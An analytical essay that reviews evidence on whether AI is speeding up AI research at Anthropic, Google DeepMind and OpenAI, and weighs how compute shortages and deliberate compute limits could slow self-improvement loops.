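Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

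### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Tadepalli objects that METR overlooks purchases of compute when it gives AI 80 percent of the credit. When AI speeds up researchers, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a reason to buy more R&D compute. Tadepalli therefore gives AI 44 percent of the credit, compute 36 percent and other factors 20 percent. AI and compute together still get 80 percent, so the dispute is about how to divide that share between them.

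A simple calculation with the Cobb–Douglas formula gives the same split, using a weight of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. It assumes that the company buys compute until another dollar of it would bring less than a dollar's worth of progress, and that neither the price of compute nor the value of progress changes. The company's compute then grows by the same factor as its effective labour, so the 80 percent divides in proportion to the weights, with $0.55 \times 80 = 44$ percent for AI and $0.45 \times 80 = 36$ percent for compute.

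The weak point is the constant price. If AI makes researchers five times as productive, the company would want five times as much compute, and it might have to pay much more per chip to get that quickly. Suppose the price rises by $\varepsilon$ percent for every 1 percent of extra compute. The company then buys less, and compute's share of the credit falls to

$$\frac{36\%}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

If doubling the company's compute also doubles the price per unit, $\varepsilon$ is 1, and compute gets 18 percent of the credit while AI gets 62 percent. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the shares are 24 and 56 percent. If the company can't get any more chips, compute gets no credit and AI gets the full 80 percent. With these weights, AI's share can fall below 44 percent only if compute becomes cheaper in bulk.

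It is also unclear whether faster researchers led to any extra purchases. Earlier in the year, Todd (2026) noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and that more revenue means more money for compute. The company might have bought many of the same chips even if its researchers had not become faster. Settling this would require figures for Anthropic's R&D compute over time, which are not public.

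How to divide the credit depends on the question. To estimate how much slower Anthropic would be without AI, it makes sense to include compute that the company bought because of AI. To estimate what AI could do with a fixed number of chips, we should leave that compute out. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration is a factor of $1.9^{0.8} \approx 1.7$, and 44 percent is a factor of $1.9^{0.44} \approx 1.3$. The lower figure would still be a real acceleration, but a much weaker reason to expect software to take off by itself.

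### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's result and argues that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of 2. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

In this argument, a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. AI speeds up only the software part, so doubling the overall pace of progress requires software progress to more than double. If software used to contribute half of all progress, it now has to improve three times as fast. If it contributed two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

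Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas formula, software progress grows with the square root of labour. Making software progress 2 to 3 times faster then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide an ever larger boost to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months AI would need to multiply research labour by roughly 10, but warns that the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

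Tenfold labour here means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day. This is more than ten times the staff would achieve, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra notes that the estimate is close to the 12-fold speedup in the staff polls, though the match is less convincing because the polls were not a careful measurement.

The result is sensitive to the estimate of overall progress. With METR's alternative estimate of 1.4, and software contributing two thirds, software has to grow only 1.6 times as fast. Squaring that means labour has to increase 2.6 times, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. The result also depends on software's share of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. If software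 contributed 90 percent, doubling the total would require it to grow about 2.1 times as fast and labour to increase 4.5 times.

The increase in labour needed for a 2.5-fold gain in software progress depends on compute. The estimate of about 6 times the labour comes from squaring 2.5. If Tadepalli's objection is right, a company that expands its experiments along with its labour needs only 2.5 times as much of both. With a tighter compute bottleneck (an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, close to the one for manufacturing) and no extra compute, the same gain would require almost 11 times the labour.

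Researchers have therefore probably sped up by more than model progress has, unless Anthropic also added a lot of experiment compute, but Cotra's tenfold figure is less certain. Cotra also suggests that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the assumptions behind the tenfold figure weigh against this. If a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress, the next doubling needs another large multiple of labour, and the company has to find it while research gets harder.

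### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

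AI thus writes most of DeepMind's code without a visible change in how fast the company's models improve. AI may still have contributed, because if research gets harder as models improve, a steady pace requires more and more effort, and AI may have supplied some of it. DeepMind and Anthropic also use different indexes, so the difference between them may come partly from the benchmarks. Adding other companies' models is alone enough to lower METR's estimate for Anthropic from 1.9 to 1.4.

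About six weeks later, in an interview from 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report by calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This definition covers much more than a process in which each gain makes the next easier to find, and DeepMind could meet it even with a perfectly steady index.

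A company can also release models more often without progressing faster, for example by releasing them twice as often with half the usual improvement in each. Kavukcuoglu may know of gains since October that the report missed, but the interview is much weaker evidence than a measured trend.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of measure in November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, which is how badly each one predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The text used for the test is code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models did not train on. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety limits.

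*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as companies add compute and data, would suggest a slowdown.

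But a sevenfold change in the slope doesn't mean research became seven times as fast. The earlier line was nearly flat because OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points to the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years by other means, such as reinforcement learning. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

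The break could be a delayed recovery. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming together. The company could then have made several larger training runs in quick succession with compute it already had. On this account, the loss would fall quickly for a while even without any contribution from AI.

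This explanation fits the timing well, and the loss data alone can't rule it out. If it is right, the curve should flatten again once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and its spare compute. If the loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, a one-time recovery becomes much harder to believe.

The measurement also has problems. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of text, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects loss per token unless someone corrects for it.

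Capability indexes show no such break for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible reason that METR gave in a note from 5 December. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. Models differ in how much they benefit from those extra tokens, so a model with a much lower loss may not have an equally large advantage on benchmarks. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note had less review than METR's usual reports.

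Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in pretraining, possibly as early as 2027. OpenAI's record measures how good its models are, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed to their recent improvement.

### How much the agents do alone

Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI as an assistant. Engineers at Anthropic direct and review the code that Claude writes, and human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code grows. At Google DeepMind, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The other 12 percent or so were closer to autonomous work, but some may have needed no help because they were very simple.

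Anthropic describes one test that is plainly a self-improvement loop. It gives Claude the code that trains a small model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real training speedups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. They do show how quickly the models got better at this kind of loop.

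A second experiment gave the agents more freedom. They had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their results. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Being able to test hundreds of ideas against a fixed score gives agents a large advantage, which they wouldn't have on a problem that nobody knows how to score.

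Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic looked for moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. In the 129 cases tested, Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time.

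If one in ten decisions in real research is a wrong turn, and these percentages hold in general, the model would beat the researcher about $0.1 \times 64 + 0.9 \times 20 \approx 24$ percent of the time. That makes it useful for second opinions, but a company that let it make every decision would do worse than one that left decisions to its researchers.

In interviews at Anthropic, METR similarly found that, as of October, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon. The report gives no separate figures for the individual stages of training.

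## Limited access to accelerators, and compute as a brake

An AI company runs its training, experiments and agents on the same stock of accelerators, and the size of that stock depends on how many chips the world produces and who can buy them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. About 16 million of these H100-equivalents were running by then if installing a chip takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

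The total supply of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023.

The capacity to run agents has grown faster still. It grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The difference comes largely from newer chips, which improved in ways that operations per second don't measure, such as memory. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights and the KV cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the chip's fast memory, so the software has to move part of the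 cache to slower storage.

Suppose a model's weights take up 40 gigabytes and each agent's conversation takes up 4. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for the weights and 10 conversations, and a newer chip with 160 has room for the weights and 30. If the newer chip also does arithmetic twice as fast, it can hold three times as many agents with twice the computing power.

This matters for self-improvement loops because research requires both agents and experiments. If a company kept dividing its chips in the same proportions, the number of agents per unit of experiment compute would rise about 1.8-fold a year ($4.6/2.6$). Experiments would then become the scarcer input, and in economic models that scarcity caps the pace of progress. The imbalance is smaller in practice because many experiments consist mostly of running a model on tasks, which newer chips also speed up.

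Demand for agents could still absorb the new capacity. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. A full year at that rate would multiply it by about 4,000, so either the growth slows soon or chips will have to be diverted from other work. Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming*, expects a shortage first in the long-context work that agents do, with higher prices for the best models.

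### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and data centres between July and September 2026. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly than Anthropic's, at about threefold a year. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers.

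Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, examines how the company uses its R&D compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of that compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and safety work used about 6 percent. A summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), reports a separate measure, by which Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D.

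Cunningham and colleagues' second method for estimating the loop's strength needs agent compute's share of research spending, and the 12 percent is the closest public figure to that share. At 12 percent, each point on the capabilities index adds about 2 to 4 percent to research effort, far below the roughly 15 percent needed to sustain the pace without more chips or staff. But the figure covers only one week, and Anthropic's category may include experiments that agents start as well as the agents themselves. The share could also rise quickly.

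A company can move chips between these uses. If R&D takes 60 percent and customers take 30, closing the service to customers would increase R&D's compute by half. The company could do this only once, and it would lose the revenue that pays for next year's chips.

### Developers with less compute

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably had more than a million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned far more than any of them, but its AI laboratory shares those chips with cloud customers and other Google products. The five developers with the most AI compute together probably used less than half of the world's total.

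The gap between countries is larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. US export controls keep Chinese companies from freely buying the best American chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

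Chinese developers have described this effect. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model has less world knowledge than the best closed models because its training used fewer operations. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could put a huge amount into next-generation research. Lin's complaint is more relevant here because a developer that is short of chips has to serve its customers first, so the shortage mainly limits experiments.

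These companies have adapted partly by writing software for the chips they could get. DeepSeek trained its earlier V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and the parts that process a given token may be on different machines. DeepSeek limited each token to parts on at most four machines, which reduced traffic over the slow links. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time to process. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 in fewer steps by using Muon, the optimizer from the speedrun.

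Developers can also run fewer experiments by copying others. They can train a model on the output of a stronger one (distillation) or use published methods without repeating the search that found them. Others get around the controls. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought about $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

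How much a shortage slows research depends on how well labour can replace compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the Cobb–Douglas formula with a weight of 0.45 for R&D compute. With the same labour and a tenth of the compute, a company would make progress about 35 percent as fast ($0.1^{0.45} \approx 0.35$). That is a serious handicap, but much smaller than the tenfold gap in compute. The formula leaves out what the company can copy. The estimate also fits the speedrun results, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed about as much of the gap to the human record as Claude Opus 5.

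Universities and small firms face tighter compute limits. The Darwin Gödel Machine left out model training, and other loops were measured less thoroughly. Lee and colleagues had no separate test tasks for one benchmark, and Weco AI couldn't afford enough runs to get a conclusive result from its ignition test. Small groups can find improvements more easily than they can confirm them, because searching on a small budget is fairly easy (ELITE's search cost $8) but careful measurement is often unaffordable.

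### Four ways to limit compute

Governments or companies might also limit compute deliberately to slow research. In Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement, only compute limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It also calls compute one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Inspectors can monitor chips more easily than ideas because chips are physical objects that use a lot of power.

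A limit could apply to four different quantities, and each would affect different loops:

| What the limit applies to | Loops it would slow | Loops it would hardly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | Building a larger successor model | Rewriting harnesses, tuning kernels, small training experiments |
| A company's total R&D compute | Most loops in the company, above all those that test ideas on large models | Cheap harness loops, and any loop outside the company |
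| Budget of each agent | Long searches by a single agent | Many short searches, and experiments that people start |
| Supply of new chips | Loops that need more compute every year | Loops that fit on chips already installed |

Many proposed rules limit single training runs because these are large and fairly easy to define. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists proposals under which developers would have to report runs above a threshold, or governments would monitor or ban them. If the limit were $10^{26}$ operations, a run of that size would need about 7,900 H100s for a year, since an H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. A company with a million H100s would use less than 1 percent of its annual capacity on such a run, and could use the rest for experiments and agents without breaking the limit. Training the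 small speedrun model takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, so a company could train it 50 million times before the total reached $10^{26}$.

A limit on total R&D compute would have much broader effects. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a company that keeps its chips but uses fewer of them to make its models more capable. In an illustrative example, the company cuts the share of compute for capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent and raises the share for customers to 51 percent.

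To make this checkable, the company would log every job with its GPU-hours, owner, code and data. If an agent started the job, the log would name the agent, which matters when an autonomous loop launches hundreds of experiments a night. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of a random sample of the projects classed as other work. An outside auditor would check both. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. Two of the ways to cheat that worry them most are running research on outside computers, so that it never enters the log, and labeling capabilities research as something else.

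A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research also becomes less effective as total compute grows. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 percent reduces the compute for this research by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, the research is back to its old amount of compute in about ten months. The limit would need to cover the absolute amount as well, or the share would have to keep falling.

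Budgets for individual agents are the easiest limit to set, because a harness can stop an agent that has spent its money. Such budgets would shorten runs like Claude Fable 5's week on the speedrun. But a company could start more agents, and Cai and colleagues found that several short attempts can beat one long run. Agents can also learn to do more with a budget, as the final agent in AIDE² did by using shorter prompts. A quota therefore has to cover all agents together. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. If agent use at Anthropic grows at a rate close to OpenAI's monthly doubling, a limit near the present 12 percent would restrict agents almost immediately. People could still run as many experiments as before, so the limit would slow autonomous research more than research in general.

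Restricting the supply of chips works slowly, because installed chips keep running and their owners can use them for anything. It also restrains some developers much more than others, as the export controls do. Supply may become a brake even without new laws. Epoch AI considers a case in which the two largest AI companies start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would use about 80 percent of the world's compute, and after that they could grow only about as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would then have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

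### Do software gains cancel a limit?

The main objection to any fixed limit is that better software lets the same chips do more. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued, a fixed cluster could after two years do the work of

$$6 \times 6 = 36$$

such clusters using today's methods. A training run limited to $10^{26}$ operations could match one that would need $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ today. To hold capability constant instead, regulators would have to lower the limit to about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ after two years, an amount that about 220 H100s can supply in a year. Many more organisations own 220 chips than 7,900, so the regulators would have many more of them to watch.

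The rate is very uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts it at about 3.5-fold a year, which gives 12 times the work after two years instead of 36. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the progress may come from better data, or from a few methods that help most at large scale. A small cluster would gain less from such methods than the average suggests.

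Anthropic's recent figures strengthen the objection. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said many used far fewer. A limit at that level would have allowed most of the year's releases.

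On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) sees this as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One such plan would let developers publish their algorithms, on the assumption that every cluster big enough to use them is monitored. If a frontier model needs less compute than people thought, some unmonitored clusters may already be big enough. Another user replies that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. Kaplan's statement also covers only the training of the released models, not the experiments that found the training methods, which may have used far more compute than the final runs.

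The best reply to the objection is that finding better software also takes experiment compute. Companies achieved the sixfold rate while their compute was growing several-fold a year, so it is weak evidence of what they would achieve with a fixed amount. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI models' time horizon, which can happen only if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

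We can estimate the size of this effect with Tadepalli's formula. Suppose a company cuts its capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of a fixed stock of chips and keeps the same research labour. Software progress then slows to

$$\left(\frac{20}{66}\right)^{0.45} \approx 0.58$$

of its old pace. A sixfold annual gain becomes $6^{0.58} \approx 2.8$, and two years bring about an 8-fold gain instead of a 36-fold one. The limit still erodes, but much more slowly. The brake would be stronger if large experiments are hard to replace, and weaker if each software gain makes the remaining experiments cheaper. Tadepalli's argument that AI deserves less than half of the credit for Anthropic's acceleration also favours limits on R&D compute over limits on single runs.

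Barnett offers the strongest evidence that such limits would leave a lot of research unaffected. The paper lists 36 algorithmic innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute their inventors needed. About half would have been possible on a machine with eight H100s. The count gives every innovation the same weight, though, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measurable efficiency gains to two changes, both of which matter more at larger scale. Inventing a method on eight chips also doesn't show that it works on a frontier model. A strict limit on R&D compute would therefore mostly slow the testing of ideas at scale, while agents could go on proposing ideas and trying them on small models, for example in the NanoGPT speedrun, which eight H100s can run around the clock.
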